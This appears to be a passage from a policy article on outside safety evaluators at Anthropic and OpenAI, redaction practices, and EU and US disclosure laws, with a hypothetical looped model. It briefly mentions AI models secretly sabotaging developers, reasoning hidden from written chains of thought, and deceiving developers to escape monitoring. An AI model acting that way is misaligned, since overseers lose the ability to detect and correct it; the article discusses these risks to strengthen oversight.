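Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of three levels Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators study narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, started at this level with the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

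Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said the same information could be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. Architecture is an obvious example. Experts also worried that the companies choose their own reviewers, which gives reviewers who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

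### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies deception by AI models, Transluce builds tools for examining them, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

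| Assessor and company | Subject | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
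| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to the dispute over Astra. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims, including the claim that any reasoning behind sabotage would be detectable. To judge this claim, they would want to know how much a model can compute without writing anything down and whether OpenAI could increase that amount. They can also test the claim, for example by checking which harmful tasks the model completes when its written reasoning looks innocent.

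Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reprints Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects the conclusion. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

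OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may do so to protect intellectual property, for security, or because access is technically impractical. Here too, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavorable. But a design detail can be both valuable and embarrassing, and outsiders would have trouble proving why OpenAI withheld it.

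Critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Reading Slack would help an assessor find unexpected problems, but it could also expose secret designs.

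The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had co-written the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who remember the case may hesitate to tell an assessor about a sensitive design. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

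### When a redaction matters

A reader of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing text would change the conclusion. METR has tried to solve this by reviewing the redactions. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons for doing so were convincing.

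METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied a similar check to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, it knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. This statement reveals nothing a competitor could use, and readers who trust METR no longer have to guess what the redactions might hide.

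This works for redactions but not for information that METR never received, so a complete statement would also report the requests a company had refused. The wording would need care, because "Harrow refused to say how many times its model repeats its layers" reveals that the model loops. "Harrow refused two requests about architecture" hides the loop but still lets readers know that the assessment has a gap. Evaluators could include the number of refusals in every report, even when it is zero, so that readers couldn't infer anything from the sentence being there.

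### Confidential filing in Europe

Unlike outside evaluators, who depend on a developer's invitation, a regulator can require disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must include, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

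Companies can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI rules. A signatory must send the AI Office a report by the time a model goes on sale, a requirement TNW described in connection with Astra. The report must include a high-level description of the architecture and of how the model differs from the company's earlier ones. The code also lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard. If the public needs information about serious risks, the company publishes a summary and may leave out sensitive commercial details.

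In principle, this largely suits a laboratory with a secret design, because the regulator learns what kind of model it is dealing with while competitors get only the summary. But "a high-level description" could be as short as "a transformer with a mixture of experts". The number of parameters doesn't reveal the depth either, since Harrow's looped model has the same number whether it uses two passes or 16, so the AI Office would have to ask for the depth specifically. The Act lets the European Commission demand further information and, for some evaluations, access to the model or its source code, but the Commission also needs staff who know what to look for.

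Another weakness is that the report isn't due until the model enters the market. By then the company has paid for the training and may have used the model internally for months. Redwood's proposal would cover the model while it was still a prototype. The public also has to trust that officials have read the report and would act on it, because officials can't publish the evidence.

### American laws and the White House accord

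California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, but it doesn't require them to disclose the architecture. Developers may remove trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the removed material was a trade secret or just an unfavourable test result.

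SB 53 deals more directly with the possible results of a dangerous design by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company would have to report such a case whatever the model's architecture, but only after noticing the deception, which is harder to do when it can read less of the model's reasoning.

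The law also gives special whistleblower protection to employees who assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer who works only on architecture may not qualify, although that engineer could be among the few who know how deep a model is. This protection does not cover leaks to the press, such as describing a secret design to The Information.

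New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and lets them redact trade secrets, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. It has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on the state's general labour law. Neither state requires a developer to tell anyone how much its model can compute without writing any text.

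The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic says that signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI said its four assessors would support its commitments under the accord. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

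An auditor of internal controls wouldn't need to publish anything about a design. It could check that the company calculates the depth of each model before training, that a named person approves any large increase, and that nobody changes the number of passes in a released model without new tests. It might then report publicly, in one sentence, that the company had followed its policy. The value of that report would depend on the policy, since a company could comply fully with a limit as loose as 250 passes.

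### Antitrust and a shared limit

A shared limit on depth would be an agreement between competitors to restrict their products, which can lead to antitrust claims. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

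The suit contains only allegations, but it could still make companies cautious. A limit on depth might reduce a model's quality as well as its risks, and customers could argue that competition would have given them a better product. Even a public offer such as "we will stay below twice GPT-4's depth if our rivals do" might look like an invitation to make a deal. Company lawyers may therefore prefer vague statements about readable reasoning to the precise technical limits that Kokotajlo wanted.

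Separate disclosures carry less of this risk. Each company could decide on its own to publish the depth of its models, using a method from Redwood or another outside group, without promising to stay below any level. Customers and governments could compare the figures, and a company that built a much deeper model would have to explain why. A binding limit would be safer for companies if it were set by law, because they could obey it without making an agreement with their competitors.
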